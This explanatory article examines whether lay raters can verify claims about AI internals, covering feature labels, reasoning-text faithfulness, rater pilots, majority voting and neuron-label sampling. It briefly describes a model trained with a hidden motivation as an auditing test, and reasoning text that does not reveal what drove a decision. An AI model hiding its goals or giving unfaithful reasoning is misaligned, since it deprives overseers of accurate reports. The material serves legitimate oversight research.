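# When non-expert raters can and cannot verify claims about AI cognition

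## What is being checked, and what would settle it

Non-expert verification of claims about AI cognition means asking people without specialist training to check statements about what goes on inside an AI model. These statements may concern what some part of the model responds to, why the model gave a particular answer, whether it deceived a user, or whether it feels anything. "Cognition" here refers loosely to the processing between a model's input and its output, and does not imply that models think as people do.

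Non-expert raters judge claims without training in the subject. Many are crowd workers, whom researchers hire by the task through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Developers use them partly because a single model can have millions of internal components that need descriptions. Researchers often rely on crowd workers to grade these descriptions, as Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues note in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025). A newer reason is that people without training can now read some of the material. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has a method for turning a model's internal numbers into English sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) contrasts this method with earlier tools, whose output only trained researchers could interpret. Non-experts can read these sentences but can check only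 some of them.

### What raters look at

A large language model passes text through a stack of layers as long lists of numbers called activations. Each place in a list is a neuron. Reading neurons one at a time rarely works, because a neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things and each concept is spread over many neurons. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) connects this to the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models often need to represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the network's activity, meaning a particular mix of many neurons, that researchers take to stand for one concept. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2024) compares neurons to letters and features to the words they form.

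The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a longer list in which few entries are active, then tries to rebuild the original from that list. Training penalises it for rebuilding badly and for using too many entries at once. The entries get their names, or feature labels, only afterwards, commonly when someone collects the passages on which an entry is most active and asks a language model what they have in common. A label is therefore a guess from examples, though it can be a good one. The feature that Anthropic labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" responded to mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese and Russian, and to a picture of it.

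Raters can read a model's reasoning text without any special tool. This text, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that many models write before the final answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, observe that it contains planning, expressions of doubt and apparent moments of insight, so it reads like a person thinking aloud. But the model may not use those sentences the way a reader supposes.

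### Matching a key, agreeing, and being convinced

A rater verifies a claim when their verdict matches that of an independent source of truth, called the answer key. The rater error rate is the share of judgments that differ from the key. Oikarinen and colleagues, for instance, asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a photograph showed a given thing, such as a lizard, and compared their answers with the labels that came with the photographs. The workers were wrong about 13 percent of the time. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) formalizes this idea with a function *v* that assigns "true" or "false" to every statement in a set *S*. Neither the person nor the model can consult *v* during the review, and *S* excludes statements without a definite truth value.

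Agreement among raters is weaker evidence, since they can all misread something the same way. Levy and colleagues asked 80 people which earlier sentence of a reasoning text had influenced a later one. The most common answer was right only about 40% of the time, even on questions where at least half of the readers agreed.

Being convinced is weaker still. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

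The fact that people make better decisions with an explanation does not show that the explanation is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model worked.

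Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". This is a good reason not to ask raters whether an explanation seems right, but evaluators still do. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) notes that studies of non-expert users often measure whether an explanation appears coherent and reasonable, which is a measure of plausibility. People can still take part in such tests in other ways. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves describe forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and guesses what the model will output. The guess is scored against the model's real output, so the person's opinion of the explanation is not part of the score. A good score shows that the explanation carries information about the output, but not that the model computed the output that way.

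### Four kinds of claim and where their keys come from

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to match claims to the evidence they need. Its example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Observation can show that some internal activity goes along with refusing. Altering that activity and counting refusals can show that it has an effect, under the conditions the researchers tried. A claim about what the model would have done on one particular prompt, had the activity been different, belongs on the highest rung. Evidence from a lower rung is not enough to justify a claim on a higher one. For deciding who should check a claim, it is more useful to sort claims by whether they concern visible content, cause, disposition or experience.

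Raters can settle a visible-content claim by looking at the input or output, for example to see whether a picture contains a lizard or whether the reasoning text mentions the price. The answer key is a set of labelled inputs, which lay people can produce themselves with enough care and repetition. More claims about model internals than one might expect are at least partly of this kind. Checking the claim that a neuron detects lizards requires three things: a record of when the neuron fired, which a computer supplies; a judgment about each picture, which a rater supplies; and a correlation between the two. However, correct labels do not always settle what a neuron represents. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no men who are not doctors. A neuron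 active on those sentences might stand for "doctor" or for "male", and raters who label every sentence correctly cannot tell which unless they also see sentences about female doctors or men who are not doctors.

A causal claim is about what produced an output, and settling it requires changing the suspected cause and comparing the results. Levy and colleagues did this by deleting one sentence from a reasoning text, having the model write a later sentence again with everything else in place, and recording whether its meaning changed. To test internal parts, researchers use ablation, which switches a component off, or steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations. Only someone who can run and alter the model can do these tests, which in practice means an engineer or a researcher. The test results also deserve some suspicion. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must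 Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions its tests needed to support its causal claims.

Dispositional claims are about how a model will behave in cases not yet seen. To check such a claim against held-out behaviour, someone sets aside a batch of inputs, collects predictions, and then runs the model. This requires access to the model but no understanding of its internals. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) says that a user study could refute the claim that a person can predict a model's behaviour on unseen inputs. Choosing the inputs takes care, because a prediction that holds on familiar cases may fail on unfamiliar ones.

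An experience claim holds that a model is conscious or feels something, and there is no agreed answer to check it against. Labels, deletions and predictions yield facts about inputs, mechanisms and behaviour, but two people can accept all of these facts and still disagree about whether the model feels anything. The claim may well be true or false, but nobody can establish which, so surveys on AI consciousness record only what people believe.

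When researchers have no answer key for claims about causes and dispositions, they can create one. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that drove dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Automated auditors then tried to name the motivation. Those with the new sentence-producing method succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, and those without it less than 3 percent. The experimenters know the correct answer because they created it, but it is much less certain how closely trained-in motivations resemble ones that arise by accident. Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model.

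One short explanation can mix several kinds of claim. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave a Claude model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The method's explanation wrongly attributed to the input a phrase about wearing a white jacket, an error anyone holding the input can catch. The same explanation also indicated that the model was planning to rhyme on "rabbit". To test this, the researchers edited the explanation to be about a mouse, converted it back into numbers and used them to steer the model, which changed the rhyme about half the time. They analysed errors only in statements about the input text, because the model's beliefs can't be observed. A rater who counts invented details therefore learns little about how often the statements about planning are wrong.

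### One loose claim as four questions

Suppose raters receive the claim that "the model had decided before it reasoned". Nobody can check it as it stands, because "decided" has no fixed meaning. The sentence could express different kinds of claim, and each raises a different question.

| Kind | The claim as a question | What would settle it | Can a lay rater answer from the page? |
|---|---|---|---|
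| Visible content | Does the reasoning text name the final answer before working through the problem? | Reading the text | Yes |
| Cause | Would the model have given this answer without the reasoning text? | Removing the text and running the model again | No |
| Disposition | On new questions of this type, will the answers with and without reasoning match? | Running the model both ways on held-out questions | No, though a rater can make a prediction |
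| Experience | Was the model aware of having made up its mind? | No agreed method | No, and a specialist cannot either |

A rater can easily answer the first question, but can infer little about the others from a "no". *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model that read only the reasoning text with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the eventual answer from activations. This reader model had to report whether the reasoning so far had settled on an answer. On fairly easy multiple-choice questions, the probe could predict the answer near the start, well before the reader model could. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved almost in step for DeepSeek-R1, while a smaller gap remained for GPT-OSS. On an easy question, then, a rater may be right to report "no answer yet" from the text even when the eventual answer can already be predicted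 from the model's activations.

On the causal question, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, replaced the reasoning text with an ellipsis. In 18 of 20 pairings of model and task, at most a fifth of the answers changed, which suggests that the models had decided on their answers before writing out the reasoning. But when the researchers substituted misleading reasoning on a task about spotting anachronisms, more than half of the answers changed in every model, so the text can change an answer even when the model doesn't need it to reach one.

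In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could usually predict from a model's activations, before its first word of reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. They then steered the models toward or away from calling one, which reversed between 7 and 79 percent of the choices, depending on the model and test. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With steering, it shifted in its reasoning text from the song to the volume control and concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. A reader could see that this argument was clumsy, but even careful reading would not reveal that steering had caused the decision, because the text does not mention it.

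The answer to the dispositional question varies with the task. Gemma 2 9B, one of the models Cox and colleagues tested, scored 65.4 percent on logical deduction without reasoning and 89.6 percent with it, so at least 24 percent of its answers must have differed between the two conditions. On anachronisms, its score went from 87.4 to 87.8 percent. Someone who had seen only the anachronism results would predict badly how much reasoning changes the score on logical deduction.

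Specialists also use "decided" to mean that a probe can recover the answer early. Cox and colleagues found that a probe could do this on most of their tasks, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, show why that may mislead. Just before a model mentioned a wrong candidate, their probe identified the upcoming candidate 96.6 percent of the time and the final answer only 22.1 percent, near chance. A probe can thus pick up the next word rather than a settled choice. This does not refute the probe definition in general, because in a different model and task they found the final answer easier to read than the next mention. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a policy whose choice became readable only at the end of its reasoning. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) instead dates commitment from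 when the model's own preference among answers becomes stable. Because researchers still disagree about what "decided" should mean, a lay rater given the loose claim has to invent a definition before checking anything.

Lay raters can still do part of the work on the harder versions. Once an engineer has run the model with and without its reasoning, a lay rater can judge whether the two answers amount to the same thing, because that is a visible-content question. Researchers in scalable oversight look for arrangements like this, which help people supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided. Their methods include decomposition, which splits a claim into smaller checks, and consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer while a person questions it. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. Researchers need questions with known answers to test any of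 these methods, as in sandwiching, where non-experts with help try to reach the answers that experts give. Most experiments therefore use ordinary questions with an answer key, and their results bear only indirectly on claims about model internals.

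## Testing raters on known answers and deciding how many to use

Questions with known answers also let an evaluator find out whether a particular group of raters can do a particular job. Before sending out thousands of unchecked claims, the evaluator gives the raters a small batch with known answers and counts how many they get right. This pilot has to use the same kind of claim as the real work, because a rater who reliably spots lizards in photographs may be bad at predicting what a model will do next.

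### Running the pilot

Most of the effort goes into building the items, especially the answer key. Online retailers, for example, run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a web page to different visitors at random and see which does better. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, wanted to know whether human experts could pick the winner from screenshots. A catalogue of past tests listed winners, but 44 percent of them came from tests whose results could easily have been luck. Dooskin therefore built the 50 pilot items only from tests with a statistically significant winner, hid the key from the raters, and discarded any answer where the rater recognised the test.

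An engineer has to test causal and dispositional claims about an AI model before the pilot starts, so that the results can serve as the answer key.

The next step is to set the chance level. Guessing scores 50 percent on two-option items and 25 percent on four-option items, but only if the right answers are evenly spread. In Dooskin's catalogue, the new page beat the old one 76 percent of the time, so someone who always picked the new page would look skilled. An AI judge was right on 75.8 percent of the 33 held-out tests where it was most confident, but always picking the new page would have scored 93.9 percent. The same problem can arise with feature labels. If 5 percent of the pictures contain a lizard, a rater who always answers "no" without looking is right 95 percent of the time.

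Dooskin avoided this in the pilot by having the old page win exactly 25 of the 50 items. When the items can't be balanced, Cohen's kappa corrects for the imbalance. Kappa is (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the share of answers that match the key and e is the share that would match by luck, given how often each option appears in the answers and in the key. Guessing gives a kappa of about 0, and a perfect score gives 1.

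Attention checks are items that anyone who reads them will get right, such as an instruction to choose the third option. They distinguish raters who aren't paying attention from raters who can't do the task. Before looking at any scores, the evaluator should decide how many failed checks will exclude a rater. Excluding raters for wrong answers on the pilot items would inflate the accuracy reported for the remaining raters on those same items.

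Raters for the test should come from the same pool, and receive the same pay, as raters for the real work. Entry tests change who is in that pool. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, hired Mechanical Turk workers to judge news articles. Applicants had two tries at a quiz on the instructions and had to answer two of four political knowledge questions correctly. Of the 1,530 people assigned to the simplest version of the task, 623 qualified, compared with 622 of the 2,185 assigned to a version that also required a web search. The researchers concede that the web-search group's better results could partly reflect greater diligence among people who got through the harder entry process.

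Suppose a rater gets 35 of 50 two-option items right, or 70 percent. The standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 50, about 0.065, and a 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from 57 to 83 percent. This rules out guessing, but the rater could be barely useful or rather good. With 31 right, the interval runs from 49 to 75 percent, so the rater could be guessing. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many items, so a score of 70 percent on 200 items gives an interval of 64 to 76 percent. Adding raters does not replace adding items. Twenty people answering the same 50 items produce 1,000 judgments, but if those items happen to be easy, all twenty scores will be too high.

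### Sandwiching

A pilot can also test raters who have help. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, which uses a task that a model does better than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get expert-quality results from the model without any expert input, and experts judge the results only at the end. The experiment is practice for a time when models outperform everyone and no expert can check the result.

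In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that go up to professional level. The other was QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

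| Who answered | MMLU, % correct | Timed QuALITY, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Confidence-weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The expert figures are rough, since the one for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of experts would score and the one for QuALITY comes from people without a time limit. Still, people working with the model clearly did better than either alone. Participants learned to trust the model on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option in a fresh conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. For the QuALITY stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

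The result is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers excluded one person from each group who did far better unaided than the rest (84 and 89 percent), because people who don't need help can't show whether help works. That is reasonable, but it leaves four people per task. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which wouldn't happen in real oversight, although their accuracy rose by only 0.7 percent on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work. Overconfidence is a bigger worry. With the model's help, average confidence on MMLU rose from 54 to 80 percent, and when the group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was right 81 percent of the time. Some participants had accepted false claims because they sounded plausible and were hard to check.

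These scores come from an older model, with 52 billion parameters, that missed more than 40 percent of the MMLU questions when asked directly. Today's leading models match or beat the expert estimate on MMLU, so their scores no longer fall between those of lay people and experts. Researchers now use harder questions and often replace open-ended chat with debate between models. The comparison is still worth copying, especially the score for the model alone, because without that score nobody could tell whether the people had added anything or had just passed on the model's answers.

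### Showing that a question is out of lay reach

GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard even with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts scored 34 percent, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than 30 minutes on average. Experts in the relevant field scored 65 percent, or 74 percent after leaving out questions they later judged flawed.

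The low non-expert score would prove little by itself. People might fail because they were in a hurry, couldn't look things up, or were given questions with no good answer. The time and web access they had rule out the first two explanations, and the experts' score largely rules out the third. The non-experts' searches helped them little, since someone who knew 12 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 34 percent.

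GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Its answer key is more trustworthy, but the subset can't be used to measure how often non-experts fail, because their failure was one of the criteria for including a question.

An evaluator could make the same kind of case about a claim concerning a model's internals by giving lay raters and interpretability researchers the same material, the same tools and plenty of time, then scoring both groups against the result of an intervention. The gap between the groups could be quite different from GPQA's, since none of GPQA's questions are about AI models.

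### What a majority adds

If raters beat chance but are less accurate than the work requires, the obvious remedy is to ask several and take the majority answer. If five raters are each right 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84 percent of the time. This is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right, which are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168. With fifteen such raters, the majority is right 95 percent of the time.

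When raters are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority vote less accurate. Five independent raters who are each right 40 percent of the time give a correct majority 32 percent of the time, and fifteen give one only 21 percent of the time. This follows from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, and it is why a pilot has to test the raters' accuracy before the panel votes.

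The calculations also assume that every item is equally hard. Suppose instead that raters are right 95 percent of the time on half the items and 45 percent of the time on the other half, so their average is still 70 percent. A majority of five will be right almost always on the easy half and 41 percent of the time on the hard half. That is still 70 percent overall, so the four extra raters add nothing. Fifteen raters would do slightly worse, at 67 percent. Average scores can't distinguish this case from one where all items are equally hard, so an evaluator needs to check accuracy item by item. Reasoning text has produced items that most raters get wrong, as when Levy and colleagues' readers agreed with one another and were mostly wrong.

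### When raters share their mistakes

Raters can make the same mistakes because the items are hard, their training is similar, or they share the same folklore. A standard formula estimates that *n* raters whose errors have an average correlation of *r* provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent raters. This effective number falls from *n* when *r* is 0 to one when *r* is 1. For any *r* in between, it stays below 1/*r* no matter how many raters are added.

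The formula comes from the variance of an average. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of a panel's share of correct votes as *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* when votes are independent, where *p* is each voter's accuracy. A correlation of *r* between votes multiplies this variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, and dividing *n* by that factor gives the effective number of raters. This approximation works best when all pairs of raters are about equally correlated.

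Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the example of twelve evaluators whose training is so similar that their biases correlate at 0.9. Together, they remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent people would. Their random errors still average out, so the panel's scores look steadier than one person's but are almost as biased.

In Dooskin's A/B pilot, fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience each judged the 50 items. They were right 48.5 percent of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 items. The answers they felt sure about were right about as often, at 49.3 percent. Yet they agreed with one another well beyond chance, with an average kappa of 0.53 between pairs. The correlation in their answers was 0.54, so the fifteen experts were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Dooskin attributes this to shared folk wisdom about what makes a page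 sell.

The paper comes from a company that sells AI predictions of A/B tests and so had an interest in human experts doing badly. The paper labels the result exploratory, and with only 50 items, the experts may still have had some slight skill. Their agreement with each other is the firmer finding, and the more worrying one for anyone who works without an answer key. An evaluator who saw only the votes would have seen that experienced people largely agreed, and would have had no reason to doubt them.

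AI judges lose independence in much the same way. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how one sentence bears on another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member and about 94 percent for a simulated panel of equally accurate but independent judges. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the real and simulated panels, even with access to the correct answers. This is a reason to expect less from statistical methods that weight each rater by estimated reliability, including Bayesian ones, when most raters share the same error.

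For a pilot, *r* should be calculated from errors, meaning whether each rater was right or wrong on each item. Accurate raters often agree because they know the answers. Agreement in Dooskin's pilot is a bad sign only because the experts performed at chance.

### Why lay crowds do well on news

Lay panels have done much better at judging news. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) showed 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk the headlines and opening lines of 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged as worth checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, and their ratings correlated with one another at 0.62. When lay people also saw the publisher's name, the average rating of eight of them, split equally between left and right, correlated with the professionals' average at 0.58, a difference small enough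 to be chance. Ten ratings cost about 90 cents. Individuals often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Moderating with the Mob*. They had about 90 people and several fact-checkers judge each of 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. In *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021), they report that simple votes by ordinary crowds matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63 percent of the time, while a single fact-checker matched the other fact-checkers 72.8 percent of the time. The stories came from low-quality outlets and were so new that few corrections existed, which may have made them harder to judge.

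Resnick and colleagues collected new ratings for articles from both studies and found that the studies conflicted less than they appeared to. Allen and colleagues had compared lay panels with the average of three fact-checkers, but each fact-checker with only one other, which favoured the panels. When both were compared with the same benchmark, the lay panel did slightly worse than one fact-checker. The gap Godel and colleagues found could easily have arisen by chance, since they used only 135 stories.

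In the new data, the number of raters needed depended heavily on their instructions. When workers only read the article, about eight of them predicted a journalist's rating as well as another journalist could. When each had to search for evidence first, between three and four were enough, and about fifteen matched a panel of three journalists. Workers in a third group, who looked at links that earlier workers had found, agreed with one another more, but even 54 of them couldn't match three journalists, probably because seeing the same evidence led them into the same errors. Raters on a panel should therefore not see one another's answers or evidence before they vote.

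The researchers describe each rating as the sum of the truth, an offset shared by the rater's group, and personal noise. Averaging removes the noise but not the offset. Ratings from two random groups of eighteen lay raters correlated at 0.94, while ratings from eighteen liberals and eighteen conservatives correlated at 0.88. A politically balanced panel can cancel some of the offset because the two sides lean in different directions, but the A/B experts had no opposing group to balance theirs.

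Later work mostly supports the optimistic side. *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* reports that 15 ratings per headline were enough to tell true COVID-19 headlines from false ones over 90 percent of the time in almost every country. A review, *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, finds that crowd ratings track those of fact-checkers across many designs and groups of people. The evidence from live systems is more mixed. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), on the volunteer fact-checking programme of the social network X, warns that raters avoid effort and cites a comparison in which crowds matched expert accuracy in some settings and produced nothing usable in others.

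Pooling works on news because most people bring some knowledge of their own to a headline, and different people make different mistakes. Few people have any experience with a model's activations, so a lay panel interpreting them might have only a shared intuition about how minds work to pool. The panel would then resemble the A/B experts more than the news raters.

### When to add raters, train them or stop

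Before the pilot starts, the study team needs to establish how accurate the finished work must be and how large a panel the budget allows. The team can then use the pilot's results to choose one of five actions.

| Pilot result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Above chance, but the interval still includes it | Add items |
| Clearly above chance, most raters right on most items, errors weakly correlated | Add raters |
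| Too low, with mistakes that trace back to a misread instruction or a skipped step | Train, then test again on new items |
| Still near chance after training, with enough time and tools, while experts do well | Abandon the lay panel and use experts |
| Experts near chance as well | Stop asking people |

To see whether adding raters will help, the evaluator draws many random panels of three, five, nine and fifteen from the pilot's votes and plots how often each size gets the right answer. Once the curve flattens, adding raters wastes money. The correlation between raters, *r*, gives an earlier indication of whether more raters will help. At an *r* of 0.1, going from 5 raters to 15 raises the effective number from 3.6 to 6.3. At 0.5, going from 5 to 50 raises it only from 1.7 to 2.0, so the money would be better spent on training or on finding people with a different background.

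Training can be as simple as requiring a step that raters would otherwise skip, as the web search did for news. Raters should get one or two rounds of it at most, because an evaluator who keeps retraining and retesting will eventually approve someone who is guessing. If passing requires a 95% interval entirely above chance, a rater who only guesses on 50 two-option items passes about 3 percent of the time. Over five attempts with new items each time, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 15 percent.

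When experts can't judge reliably either, the answer has to come from something other than opinion, such as an experiment. A company can run an A/B test to find out which page sells better, and an engineer can test a causal claim about a model by experimenting on the model.

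## Checking labels for neurons and features

Lay raters are most clearly useful for checking the labels of neurons in image models. In the lizard example, a rater only has to mark the pictures that contain a lizard, and a computer compares those marks with the neuron's activity. The rater doesn't need to know what a neuron is or judge the label.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, worked out how to check labels on a small budget. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk and showed them one label and 15 pictures per task. Each task took about 15 seconds and cost 6 cents including fees, or $0.004 per picture judged. The hard part was deciding which pictures to show and how much to trust the answers, because the workers were often wrong.

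### Why the strongest examples are not enough

The most common way to check a label is to show raters the inputs that activate the neuron most and ask whether the label fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this measures only recall, here the share of strongly activating inputs that contain the concept. Raters never see inputs that leave the neuron inactive, so they can't tell when a label is too broad.

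The example uses six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron responds to the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". Precision in the table is the share of pictures showing the concept that activate the neuron. The correlations come from the same six pictures.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.45 |
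| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | Undefined |

"Animal" and "pet" both have perfect recall, and "dog", "cat" and "pet" all have perfect precision. Only correlation identifies "pet" as the right label. Correlation is undefined for "animal" because that label applies to every picture, which makes it useless for predicting which ones activate the neuron.

The researchers tested 18 scoring methods on neurons from image and language models. In the first test, they added each neuron's correct label to random extra inputs until it covered twice as many, which should lower a useful score. Recall never fell, while correlation fell for 99.9 percent of neurons. In the second test, they removed the label from half of its inputs, and precision failed to fall for more than half of the neurons. Correlation was one of five methods that passed both tests. It was also the best at distinguishing right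 labels from wrong ones for neurons with a known function, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron represents one category.

The correlation score is

ρ = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σₐ σ_c)

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation on picture i, cᵢ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, ā and c̄ are the averages over all n pictures, and the σs are standard deviations. A picture raises the score when activation and concept are both above average or both below. A lizard that leaves the neuron inactive lowers the score, as does a strong response to a picture of a teapot.

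### Choosing which pictures to show

Calculating this score requires a judgment on every picture in the dataset. For the 50,000 ImageNet pictures that the researchers used, this would cost about $600 per label, or around $1 million for a few thousand neurons. A small random sample is cheap but contains too few positive cases. If 1 percent of the pictures show a lizard, a random sample of 180 will include about two.

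A common shortcut is to take half the sample from the strongest activations and half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this spoils the correlation score. Strong activations are heavily overrepresented in the sample, so the score behaves like recall and no longer passes the test with extra labels.

Importance sampling also favours informative pictures, but corrects for this. The version in *Beyond Top Activations* first uses SigLIP, a model that takes little compute, to estimate how well a phrase matches each picture. For each picture, the researchers multiply two numbers: how far the neuron's activation is from its average, and how far SigLIP's estimate is from its average. The larger the product, the more likely they are to draw the picture. They make a fifth of the draws purely at random, so that pictures SigLIP got wrong can still appear.

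After collecting the ratings, the researchers multiply each picture's contribution by p/q, where p is its chance of selection under random sampling and q is its chance under the new scheme. A picture ten times as likely to appear under the new scheme therefore counts a tenth as much. This correction keeps the estimate from shifting toward recall, and the method needs about a thirteenth as many pictures as random sampling.

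Importance sampling helps more when SigLIP recognises the concept well. In a simulation with 180 pictures per neuron and no rater errors, it cut the average error in the estimated correlation from 68 to 9 percent for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. For concepts on which SigLIP performed close to chance, the error stayed at about 27 percent.

### What one "yes" is worth

The published study estimates that workers answered incorrectly about 23 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent in the 2025 preprint. Anyone who planned a study using the preprint's estimate would hire too few raters, particularly for rare concepts.

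Suppose 1 percent of pictures contain a lizard, and raters are wrong 23 percent of the time whether or not there is a lizard. Out of 10,000 pictures, 100 contain a lizard, and a rater marks 77 of those as having one. The rater also marks 23 percent of the other 9,900, which is 2,277 pictures. So 77 of the 2,354 marked pictures, about 3 percent, contain a lizard.

More raters help if their mistakes are independent. Each "yes" multiplies the odds of a lizard by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3. The odds start at 1 to 99, and three "yes" answers raise them to about 38 to 99, a probability of 27 percent.

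| Raters, all answering "yes" | Chance of a lizard at 23% error | Chance of a lizard at 13% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 6% |
| 2 | 10% | 31% |
| 3 | 27% | 75% |
| 4 | 56% | 95% |

A majority vote is more accurate than a single rater, but it doesn't adjust for how rare the concept is. If two of three raters answer "yes" and one answers "no", the vote counts the picture as a lizard, even though the "no" cancels one "yes" and the chance that the picture shows a lizard is only 3 percent. Over the 10,000 pictures, a majority vote would find about 87 of the lizards and wrongly mark about 1,330 pictures that have none.

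Bayesian pooling applies the odds calculation to each picture, combining the ratings and the estimated error rate with a prior, the probability that the concept is present before anyone has looked. The resulting probability replaces the 0 or 1 in the correlation formula. For a rare concept such as a lizard, three "yes" answers would give a value of 0.27. The prior can be the same for every picture (the researchers used 5 percent) or come from SigLIP. In simulations, the method with SigLIP's prior needed between a tenth and a half as many raters as the best simpler method to reach the same accuracy.

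Importance sampling also makes the ratings more informative, because it raises the share of pictures that contain the concept. If a fifth of the selected pictures contain a lizard, a picture that gets three "yes" answers has about a 90 percent chance of containing one.

The calculation assumes that every rater is equally likely to be wrong about every picture. The researchers also tried a version in which the error rate varied by picture and label, and it did slightly worse, possibly because even nine ratings per picture were too few to estimate the rates. Neither version corrects mistakes that most raters share.

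Better raters might help more than better ways of pooling their ratings. In a trial on ten neurons, the workers' agreement was 0.40 on Fleiss's kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, while three of the researchers reached 0.77 when rating pictures for the same neurons. Recognising an object in a photograph takes no training in machine learning, so many of the workers' errors probably came from haste or from different readings of the label. An evaluator could reduce both by using screening and attention checks in an ordinary pilot.

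### Two hundred neurons for $2,160

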